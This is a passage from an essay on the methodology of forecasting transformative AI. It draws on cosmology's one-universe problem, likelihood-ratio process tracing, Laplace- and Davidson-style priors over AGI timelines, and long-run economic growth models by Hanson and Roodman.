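This evidence is weaker when a rival theory would predict the same agreement, or when nobody knows what the rival theories are. An example is inflation, the theory that the universe expanded extremely fast in its first instant. Theorists can design a version of inflation to fit almost any early history, so a good fit does little to support it. *Cosmology as Representation* (2026) describes a similar problem across cosmology, where researchers have often established a pattern in the data without a secure explanation for it. For instance, cosmologists have measured the accelerating expansion of the universe but don't know what causes it.

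AI researchers have several measures of progress but nothing comparable to the 13 measurements of density. Naam's time horizons for work inside two AI companies were far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart, and no theory of AI progress implies how the two should be related.

### Cosmic variance

In one area, the study of the cosmic microwave background, cosmologists can calculate how much precision they lose by having only one universe to observe. The temperature of this radiation varies slightly across the sky. Cosmologists separate the variations by angular size and label each size with a whole number l, the multipole. The patches get smaller as l increases, from about 90 degrees across at l = 2 to about a fifth of a degree at l = 1000.

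Theories of the early universe do not predict which spots on the sky will be warm. They predict the average strength of the variation at each angular size, which cosmologists call its power, over all the universes that the theory allows. Our sky is a single draw from that range. At multipole l it supplies 2l + 1 independent values, and cosmologists estimate the power by squaring these values and taking the average. For n values from a bell curve centred on zero, that average has a fractional uncertainty of √(2/n). With n = 2l + 1, the formula becomes the one in *Calculation of Cosmic Background Radiation Anisotropies and Implications*:

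fractional uncertainty = √(2 / (2l + 1))

| Multipole l | Independent values | Lowest possible uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 21 | 31% |
| 100 | 201 | 10% |
| 1000 | 2,001 | 3% |

This uncertainty is called cosmic variance, and it would remain even with a perfect telescope. *Methods for CMB map analysis* (2024) illustrates it with simulated maps. Maps generated from the same theory give different measured powers, and they vary most at low multipoles. According to *Likelihood methods for CMB experiments* (2019), cosmic variance ideally limits the Planck satellite's measurements up to a multipole of about 1,500, so a more sensitive instrument could add little in that range.

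Cosmologists still disagree about at least one result because of this limit. An earlier satellite, WMAP, found less power at the largest angles than expected. Ellis reports that some cosmologists attribute this to chance, while others think it needs an explanation and might be evidence that the universe is small. Cosmologists have too few values to average, and measuring the same sky again will not produce more.

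Cosmologists know features that recur many times within the universe much better than features that occur once. *On Probability and Cosmology* (2018) explains that they can treat separate regions as if they were separate universes, but not when studying properties on the scale of the whole observable universe, since there is only one region of that size.

The transition to transformative AI also has features of both kinds. Thousands of firms may adopt AI systems, and economists can learn a lot by comparing them, but there is only one world economy whose growth rate might change. The comparison is inexact because the formula requires independent values, and firms using the same model from the same supplier are not independent.

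### How laws explain a single event

In *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that historians explain single events as Popper described, by using general laws and starting conditions. His example was a car radiator, full of water and tightly capped, on a freezing night. The laws of freezing water imply that the radiator will crack, although no law mentions this car and nobody needs to have seen it crack before.

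Hempel knew that historians seldom state their laws. He called most of their accounts explanation sketches, which further research would have to fill in. The philosopher William Dray replied in 1957 that filling in a sketch can make its law too specific to be a law. Suppose a historian explains that Louis XIV died unpopular because his policies harmed France. Some rulers harm their countries and die popular, so she has to qualify the law that harmful policies make rulers unpopular with details of the particular wars, taxes and persecutions. Once it is qualified enough to be true, it may only describe Louis's reign. Hempel could instead use a law of probability, such as that harmful policies usually make rulers unpopular. This is a weaker explanation, and the evidence for it has to come from other rulers.

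In *Cosmology and Science Education*, the historian of science Kragh (2012) suggests that cosmologists can give historical explanations without laws of the universe. For example, they can explain why the microwave background is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero by describing how the radiation cooled as the universe expanded. But this explanation still relies on laws. Gas at about 3,000 degrees released the radiation, space has since stretched by a factor of about 1,100, and physics implies that the radiation's temperature falls in the same proportion, to about 2.7 degrees. Kragh's example therefore fits Hempel's account, as long as the laws can be laws of radiation and gravity rather than laws of the universe.

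Hempel also held that a complete explanation could have served as a prediction. A driver who knew all the laws and conditions the evening before could have predicted that the radiator would crack. Forecasters of the transition lack many of the laws and most of the conditions.

### Traces and well-chosen cases

Geologists and other historical scientists usually work in the opposite direction, from a known outcome to its cause. In papers published in 2001 and 2002, the philosopher Carol Cleland described how they propose several rival causes and then search for a trace that one of them explains much better than the others. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues reported an unusually large amount of iridium in a thin layer of clay from the time the dinosaurs died out. Iridium is rare in the earth's crust and more common in meteorites. Volcanoes might also have brought it up from below, but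 geologists then found quartz grains with damage that requires an enormous shock, which volcanoes explained poorly. Most of them concluded that a large body had struck the earth. Whether the impact killed the dinosaurs was a separate question that needed its own evidence.

Cleland explained why this method works. An event usually leaves many more traces than are needed to infer it. A broken window scatters hundreds of pieces of glass, and a handful is enough to show that it broke. Prediction is harder because a single overlooked detail can change what happens next. Her account therefore helps little with a transition that has not happened, but it applies to changes already under way. If AI has begun to speed up AI research, for example, there should be traces of it.

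A researcher who can study only one case may still be able to choose which one. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, argues that a single well-chosen case can refute or support a general claim. A piece of lead and a feather fall at the same speed in a vacuum tube, and because the two materials are so different, the result should hold for almost any others. A clinic used the same reasoning to investigate whether solvents caused brain damage. It examined one workplace that followed all the safety rules, since damage there would make damage likely at more careless workplaces.

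It can be hard to know whether a case is as extreme as it seems. Flyvbjerg chose to study the Danish city of Aalborg because he believed rational planning was stronger there than anywhere else. He reasoned that if powerful interests could defeat planning in Aalborg, they could probably do so anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the research, he realised that Aalborg's chamber of industry and commerce was also much stronger than its equivalents elsewhere. A victory for business interests in Aalborg therefore implied little about other cities. His mistake shows that a researcher needs to know about other cases to judge what one case proves.

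Software engineering may be a case of this sort for AI. Computers can check much of the work, which suits current training methods. If AI systems could not speed up software work, we should doubt that they would soon speed up work that is harder to check. Their success at software supports a much weaker conclusion about other work. Flyvbjerg would not treat either result as a step towards a law, because he thinks predictive theories of human affairs probably cannot exist.

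### Four tests and their likelihood ratios

Political scientists use process tracing to test rival explanations of a single case. They look for evidence about the steps that led from cause to outcome and ask how strongly each explanation predicts that evidence. Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) distinguishes four kinds of test.

- **Straw in the wind:** The curator has large debts. This is slightly more likely if she is guilty, but plenty of innocent people have debts.
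- **Hoop:** She was in the city that night. If she was not, she is almost certainly innocent, but if she was, so were many other people.
- **Smoking gun:** The police find a scrap of the canvas in her car. This is nearly conclusive, but a careful thief would leave no scraps, so an empty car does not clear her.
- **Doubly decisive:** The museum has one door, and a camera recorded everyone who used it. The recording will either convict her or clear her.

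The strength of each test is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if she is guilty divided by its probability if she is innocent. Multiplying the odds of guilt before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Test | Probability if guilty | Probability if innocent | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
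| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 48 | 0.05 |

If the police begin with even odds, the scrap of canvas raises the probability of guilt to about 94%, while her presence in the city raises it only to 66%. Her absence would lower it to about 9%. The probabilities depend on general knowledge of how thieves and innocent people behave, although the calculation uses no law about curators or thefts.

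### A worked example: AI research by AI

Researchers disagree about what will happen as AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors. One theory is that each improvement speeds up research enough to cause a larger improvement, so progress keeps accelerating. A rival theory is that the parts of research that AI does badly keep overall progress on its earlier trend.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. In a simple loop with invented numbers, a 1% gain in AI capability raises research output by 0.6%, and a 1% rise in research output raises capability by 0.8%. The product of the two elasticities is 0.48, so an initial capability gain of 10% leads to further gains of 4.8%, 2.3% and so on, and the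 total levels off at about 19%. If the product were 1.2, each gain would be larger than the last: 10%, 12%, 14.4% and so on. Cunningham and his colleagues' rough calculation suggests that the real feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger.

The bottleneck theory relies on Amdahl's law, which gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole process runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Even if AI did 80% of the work instantly, research would be only five times as fast. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

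Evidence from 2026 bears on the choice between these theories. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate. Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

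The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch found since September 2024. In October, METR assessed Anthropic and found that progress on easily measured tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

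The probabilities below are illustrative too.

| Evidence | If self-sustaining | If held to trend | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic finds no sustained doubling | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Epoch's index rises at close to its earlier rate | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| METR finds a twofold speed-up, mostly from AI | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 |

The growth in Claude's share of the research is a hoop test. AI could hardly sustain an acceleration if it did almost none of the research, but the bottleneck theory is also consistent with AI taking over the easier tasks, so passing the test changes the odds very little.

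The lack of a sustained doubling in Anthropic's pace is weak evidence against self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number for AI research, similar to a disease's reproduction number, and gains compound whenever it exceeds 1. The number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid while it remains below 1. Epoch's index adds little further evidence, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because it partly repeats the same information. If Anthropic's pace has not doubled, we would already expect an index of the best models to look fairly steady.

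METR's finding has the largest ratio, but it is far from conclusive. METR looked only at easily measured tasks, and the finding's plausible range includes values well below a doubling, so it does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's.

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 1.8. A forecaster who began with even odds would now give self-sustaining acceleration a probability of 64%. This figure is sensitive to how she judges the evidence. If she treated Epoch's index as entirely separate evidence, with a ratio of 0.5, she would reach 53%. If she thought METR's result twice as likely under the bottleneck theory, she would reach 48%.

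### When a rival theory is missing

More seriously, the calculation leaves out a plausible theory, in which AI gives research a substantial boost that dies away, as in the example with a product of 0.48. Cunningham and his colleagues' rough estimate supports something like this. Anthropic's middle scenario also differs from both theories in the table. As The Decoder describes it, efficiency keeps improving while people still control the direction, and Anthropic believes it is on this path.

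Suppose that a limited boost would give the four pieces of evidence probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and that the forecaster starts with a probability of one third for each of the three theories. After the evidence, the probabilities are 55% for the limited boost, 29% for self-sustaining acceleration and 16% for the bottleneck theory. The same evidence that raised the probability of self-sustaining acceleration from 50% to 64% when there were two theories now lowers it from 33% to 29%. Adding the third theory leaves the ratio between the original two at 1.8.

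There may well be a fourth explanation for a speed-up on easily measured tasks. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones, since AI systems might become better at benchmarks of AI research without improving at other economically valuable work.

Better evidence could distinguish between existing theories. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* suggests measuring the strength of the feedback, how well improvements carry over into the next model, how long each development cycle takes and how quickly further progress becomes harder. A company could measure part of the feedback directly by giving some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then comparing their output.

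Comparing the proposed theories against the evidence does not give the probability that all of them are wrong. A forecaster can add an entry for "something else", but she cannot say how likely the evidence would be under a theory that nobody has stated. Cosmologists have this problem with the first instant of the universe. For later periods, well-tested physics limits the possibilities, and *On Under-determination in cosmology* (2014) observes that the doubt is often about which of the histories allowed by accepted theories actually happened. AI forecasters have no accepted theory to limit the possibilities in this way.

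## The view that earlier inventions and growth supply base rates

Forecasters who have no theory of AI progress can still take the outside view, using earlier cases to set a base rate for the transition to transformative AI. They can look up how long other ambitious inventions took, or how often the world economy's growth rate has changed. This approach works well for railways and roads, where planners have many similar projects to count, but AI forecasters have had to use cases that are much less like the one they want to predict.

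### Reference-class forecasting

In the 1970s Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school course on judgment and decision-making. Each member wrote down how long they thought the rest of the work would take, and the estimates ranged from about 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on the team, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years, yet his own estimate had been as short as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

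Fox knew the record but had not thought of using it. Kahneman's explanation was that planners imagine the work going roughly as intended and ignore each possible setback because it is unlikely. But small risks add up, so if a project has ten stages, each with an independent 95% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%.

Flyvbjerg, whose study of Aalborg appeared in the last section, turned the outside view into a procedure for large building projects. Reference-class forecasting has three steps:

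1. Choose a class of completed projects, broad enough to give useful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, such as how far costs exceeded the first estimate.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Lovallo and Kahneman add a correction for what the planner knows about the particular case. She starts from the average of the class and moves towards her own estimate only as far as her past accuracy justifies. In the house-extension example, the typical job took 18 weeks and the builder promised 12. If the correlation between his past estimates and the actual times is 0.3, the corrected forecast is 18 − 0.3 × 6, or about 16 weeks.

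Planners first used Flyvbjerg's procedure in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies. The reference class was 46 earlier rail projects, a fifth of which had exceeded their estimates by more than 57%. The promoters therefore needed about £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. In 2016, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke reported that, on records of real projects, the method predicted both cost and duration more accurately than the standard techniques they tested.

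These successes all come from kinds of project that people carry out repeatedly. Transformative AI has no earlier arrivals to compare, so a forecaster has to find another way to carry out the first two steps.

### Laplace's rule

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) adapts the outside view to an event that has never happened. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

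He starts from the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in 1774. Suppose that each year of effort has the same unknown chance p of success, and that before anyone starts, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The average of this over all values of p is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> dp = 1 / (n + 1)

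In the same way, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m years will all fail, given that n years already have:

P(no success in m more years) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Davidson counts 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020. The chance that the next 16 years also pass without it is 65/81, which leaves a 19.8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

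Davidson rejects this figure as too high. The same rule implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts. The ten-year figure rises to 99% if each attempt lasts a month and falls to 83% if each lasts two years.

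### Choosing the first-trial probability

To correct this, Davidson lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, f. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. Choosing a lower value is equivalent to adding 1/f − 2 imaginary failures before 1956, so f = 1/300 adds 298 of them. The formula becomes

P(no success in m more years) = (1/f − 1 + n) / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

With f = 1/300, the chance that the 16 years after 2020 all fail is 363/379, and the chance of AGI falls to 4.2%.

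Davidson uses several reference classes to choose f. He thinks the most relevant is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he cautiously assumes a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which gives f = 1/300. Developments that transformed work and society have been rarer, and he gets an upper limit of 1/130 by counting two of them. He has better data on notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 a year, but he considers this class the least relevant.

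He settles on 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and calls all the arguments for it fairly weak. The table applies his formula to three periods. The last column assumes that nobody builds AGI before 2027.

| First-trial probability | 2021–2036 | 2021–2030 | 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 19.8% | 13.3% | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

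For f = 1/300, moving the starting point from the end of 2020 to the end of 2026 lowers the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%, mostly because ten years remain instead of 16. The last two columns both cover ten years, so they differ only by the effect of six more failures. That effect is very small when f is low, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries learns little from another six years without it.

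During those six years, AI systems became able to complete software tasks that take an expert many hours. Yet a forecaster who counts only calendar years has to treat the period as six identical failures to produce AGI, and slightly lower her probability of AGI within ten years. She will keep lowering it until the year AGI arrives, whatever AI systems learn to do before then.

### Counting effort instead of years

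Davidson addresses this by counting the effort that goes into AI. In one version, each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI counts as an attempt. He takes 4.3% a year as a typical growth rate for research, based on American figures since 1930, and estimates from the number of published papers that AI research grew at about 11%. A year of 11% growth contains about two and a half times as many 1% increases as a year of 4.3% growth, so the 64 failed years count as about 160 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40. With f = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 459/499, or 8%.

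In another version, an attempt is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train a single AI system. Davidson expected this amount to rise very quickly as chips became cheaper and companies spent more, so his central estimate for this version was 15%. He then combined the versions, giving equal initial weight to those based on years, researchers and computation, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He acknowledged choosing the weights by intuition.

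Counting effort raises the forecast, but the forecast still falls over time if research keeps growing at 11% a year. The forecast for the next ten years goes from 5.2% at the end of 2020 to 5.0% at the end of 2026, and it can rise only if the growth of effort speeds up. Someone using Davidson's combined model who learned that AGI had not arrived by 2025 would lower the estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

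All these versions measure what people put into research, not how well the resulting systems work. Davidson accepts that this leaves out what some people regard as the most important evidence. He offers the result as a starting point that forecasters should revise after considering how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is improving.

### Allowing for "never"

Laplace's rule also implies that AGI must arrive eventually. The chance of m more failures approaches zero as m grows, however long researchers have already failed. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, discuss the same difficulty with general laws. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked it up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> without finding an exception, yet Laplace's rule gives it zero probability of being true.

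In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving half the initial probability to the hypothesis that a pattern always holds, and treating the other half as Laplace had. Wagenmakers and colleagues explain that after n cases without an exception, the probability that the pattern always holds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For AI, the pattern is that researchers fail to build AGI each year. After 64 such years, the probability that they will never succeed is 65/66, or 98.5%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 19.8% under Laplace's rule to 0.3%.

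This is far too strong a conclusion to draw from 64 years without AGI. It follows because Haldane's prior, used with Laplace's first-trial probability, implies that AI researchers will probably either succeed almost at once or never succeed, and their early failure rules out most of the first possibility. With f = 1/300, failure for 64 years is unsurprising even if AGI is possible. The probability of "never" then rises only from 50% to 55%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.9%. If the forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, as Davidson does in one calculation, that chance rises to 23%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.2%. The result again depends mostly on the choice of first-trial probability.

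### Hanson's growth modes

A forecaster can count changes in economic growth instead of inventions. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) models world economic output over two million years as a series of growth modes. In each mode, output doubles at a roughly constant rate until a much faster mode takes over.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed relative to the previous mode | Doublings of output |
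|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | at least 9.2 |

The world economy has been doubling about every 15 years. Hanson explains the difference from 6.3 years by treating the move from farming to industry as gradual and still incomplete.

He predicts the next mode by assuming that the next increase in speed will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by about 250 gives a doubling time of 1.3 weeks, and dividing it by about 140 gives 2.3 weeks. The earlier change from growth in animal brains to growth in foraging populations gives a third estimate of 2.1 weeks. A December 2000 version of the paper gives a doubling time in days instead of weeks.

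Hanson's later article for a general audience, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, gives a doubling time of a week to a month for the new growth mode. It puts the present doubling time at 15 years and says that earlier transitions made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months, which would still be extraordinary.

The date is harder to estimate than the speed. The foraging economy doubled about nine times before the next transition and the farming economy about seven, but the industrial economy had already doubled ten times when Hanson wrote the article. By that comparison, the next transition is overdue. If he instead uses animal brains, which doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, he gets a date around 2075.

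Hanson connects these figures to AI by arguing that machines able to replace most human work would affect nearly everything, because wages account for about two thirds of income in rich countries. By contrast, he argues, an improvement to one industry can raise total output only a little, because each industry is a small part of the economy. He also notes that a factory could produce machines that replace workers much faster than people can raise and educate new workers.

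Hanson tested his approach by fitting it to data up to 1900 and predicting growth over the following century. A simpler version, which adds the growth modes together, predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version, which allows a gradual transition, predicted only a 22-fold increase because it put the full arrival of the industrial mode 40 years too late. Since the industrial mode had already begun by 1900, neither result tests whether the method can predict a mode that nobody has yet observed.

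Yudkowsky compared arguments of this kind to Plato's argument from sleep to death. In his reply, *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson said he had never claimed his outside view should override every inside view. He agreed that greater uncertainty gives a forecaster more freedom to choose cases and variables, which makes the outside view less useful. But uncertainty causes the same trouble for someone using an inside view, who must decide which causes to include and how strong they are.

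### Roodman's accelerating growth

David Roodman fitted a different curve to much of the same history in a 2020 analysis for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risks. In his model growth has no separate modes. A larger economy can produce more new ideas, so its growth rate tends to rise with its size. In a simplified version without random events,

growth rate = sY<sup>B</sup>

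where Y is world output and s and B are positive constants. Each time output doubles, the next doubling takes 1/2<sup>B</sup> times as long as the last. If B is 0.5, for example, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If the next doubling took 15 years, the following ones would take 10.6 years, 7.5 years and so on. The total of this endless series is only about 51 years, by which time output would be infinite.

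The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had pointed out this consequence in 1960. They fitted an accelerating curve to world population and calculated, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

Roodman used economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and added randomness to allow for events such as plagues and wars. He then simulated thousands of possible histories. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He knew infinite output was impossible and took the result as a sign that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and might grow explosively or collapse.

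Roodman also checked his model against the past by fitting it to the data before each date and simulating what might follow. If the model were right, the actual values would be scattered evenly among the simulated ones. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also unusually high. The four values since 1990 were all unusually low. The model fits history as a whole well, but it poorly predicts the industrial revolution and recent steady growth, the two periods that matter most to someone predicting another change in the speed of growth.

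The recent gap between world output and Roodman's fitted curve has widened. To rise from $73.6 trillion in 2019 to the curve's $500 trillion in 2037, output would have to grow by an average of about 11% a year, but it has continued to grow at around 3%.

### Two curves through one history

Popper's objection applies to both models, since each describes a single course of events. Hanson has dozens of data points, but his estimate of the next mode's speed uses only three jumps, one of them in the size of animal brains. Roodman generated all of his simulated histories from the one that happened, so they are not additional evidence.

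Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* observes that the speed of growth since the industrial revolution could have come from continuous acceleration or from a new growth mode. A forecaster who accepts continuous acceleration should expect growth to speed up now, and should doubt that account when it does not. One who accepts separate modes expects steady growth until shortly before the next transition, so the last two centuries give her no reason to doubt her view and no warning of the next transition.

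The early data are also poor. Economists estimate ancient output mainly by multiplying population by a subsistence income, and the population figures are rough. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones wrote of their population estimates that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often," and many economists use those estimates.

People took up farming independently in several regions, including the Middle East, China and Mexico, so archaeologists can compare these transitions. Economists have no independent second case of industrialisation, because it began in Britain and spread from there.

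A more modest conclusion needs neither model. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, another of Davidson's 2021 reports, includes what it calls an ignorance perspective. Someone who distrusts every detailed theory of growth still knows that growth has sped up greatly over the long run, and so should give some probability to its speeding up again. The record does not give a precise probability.

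Economists can also look for a mechanism that would cause rapid growth. In many models, AI that replaces workers lets an economy grow by building machines, which produce the income to build more. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, the result depends on a very precise assumption about how output rises with the number of machines. Suppose output is proportional to K<sup>α</sup>, where K is the stock of machines. If α is exactly 1, doubling the machines doubles output, and growth continues at a constant rate. If α is 0.95, doubling the machines raises output by only 93%, and growth from this source gradually slows. If α is slightly above 1, growth accelerates without limit. Nobody can determine from past growth which value would apply to an economy run by AI.

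### Electricity as a precedent

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a different reference class in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity, the internet and other general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use. They think AI may eventually matter as much as these did, but expect its economic effects to take decades.

Their main reason is that invention is only the first stage. Companies must then develop useful products, people must start using them, and organisations must change how they work. Each stage has its own delays, and faster progress in the laboratory does not remove the delays that come later.

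American factories show how long a new technology can take to raise productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Owners who did adopt electricity often replaced a large steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, skills and management, and manufacturing productivity did not rise quickly until the 1920s.

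Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a hospital program meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who tested it independently found that it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which made it less useful to a doctor who had not yet noticed the problem. Hospitals have good reason to test such systems slowly, and regulators may require them to.

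AI researchers also expect a long delay between ability and use. In the survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, they forecast the full automation of labour 69 years after machines outperform people at every task, down from 104 years in the previous survey. Both surveys imply a long delay, but the 35-year change between them makes them weak support for any particular length.

Electricity may be a poor guide if AI can do the work needed to adopt it. An electric motor could not redesign a factory or train its staff, but an AI system that could do the work of engineers and managers might do both. It might also work through the computers that a company's employees already use. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that laws, liability and the need for trust would still limit how much authority people gave it.

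Hanson's account allows for the pattern they describe. In IEEE Spectrum, he notes that no single technology visibly changed world growth between 1950 and 2003, and he classes computers among the innovations that occur within a growth mode. He would have to put AI that can replace most human work in the same class as farming and industry. If it belongs with electricity instead, the base rate for a change of growth mode is close to zero. Critics of the outside view emphasize this freedom to choose a reference class.

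### Who has the burden of proof

Many people respond to forecasts of transformative AI by saying that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky, who shared this reaction at first, examined its assumptions and concluded that it usually relies on a reference class. A founder who says her company will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from the many start-ups that failed to become Google. Likewise, someone who forecasts transformative AI should identify the class that makes it seem unlikely and work out how much evidence would overcome that low starting probability.

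One such class is all the centuries of human history. Karnofsky gave a 15% to 30% chance that this century would be the most important one, and a critic could reply that there may be 100,000 centuries in all. He answered that foragers could hardly have launched a civilisation across the galaxy, so most past centuries were never serious candidates. This raised his starting probability to about 1 in 1,000. Reaching his figures from there would still require evidence with a likelihood ratio between roughly 180 and 430.

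The burden of proof is much lighter if we start from Davidson's estimates. The AGI that Davidson forecasts would include the systems Karnofsky has in mind, so the probabilities of the two are roughly comparable.

| AI arrives by | Davidson's central estimate | Karnofsky's estimate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |

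Karnofsky needs evidence that is good but not extraordinary, since the scrap of canvas in the museum theft had a ratio of 15. He also considered the objection that world growth has been steady for two centuries. He found it a good reason to doubt very early dates, including 2036, but a weaker reason for doubt over longer periods, because growth has sped up before. He did not think that past over-optimism about AI justified a heavy burden of proof either. He disclosed that the reports he used on these points came from the foundation where he was co-chief executive.

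How much evidence is needed depends heavily on the starting estimate. Davidson's range for 2100 runs from 5% to 35%, so reaching Karnofsky's two thirds requires a ratio of 38 from the low end and about 4 from the high end. These figures concern only whether the systems will exist. Someone who starts from Narayanan and Kapoor's reference class could accept that they will and still ask for strong evidence that the economy would change within a few years of their arrival.

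## The view that no reference class is the right one

Hanson compares transformative AI with farming and industry, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with electricity, and better calculations will not settle which comparison is right. Some critics conclude that no reference class is the right one, and that a base rate for AI mostly reflects the opinions of whoever chose the class. The problem is most serious for estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In one study of that risk, the averages for different reference classes differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

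### Reichenbach's problem

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher who defined probability as long-run frequency, described the reference class problem in 1949. Every event belongs to many classes, and the frequencies within them differ, as they did for Broad's Mr Smith. Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

This advice is hard to follow when classes overlap. Suppose a surgeon is about to operate on a smoker who runs marathons. One set of records shows complications in 200 of 1,000 smokers, and another shows them in 50 of 1,000 runners, but neither identifies the 20 patients who belong to both groups. The totals would be the same whether all 20 had complications or none did. Reichenbach saw that no calculation could supply the missing figure and that the only remedy was to collect more cases. A forecaster of AI can't do this as a surgeon can,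 because advanced AI would be an invention and might also act as a new kind of intelligent agent, and no earlier case was both.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that most rivals of the frequency interpretation of probability also face the reference class problem, which philosophers usually regard as a problem for frequentists. The classical interpretation defines probability as a share of equally possible cases, so a probability depends on how we divide up the cases. If the cases are "AI causes extinction" and "it does not", the probability of extinction is a half. Dividing the second case into three possible futures lowers it to a quarter. The propensity interpretation defines probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, so a probability depends on which features we include in the set-up.

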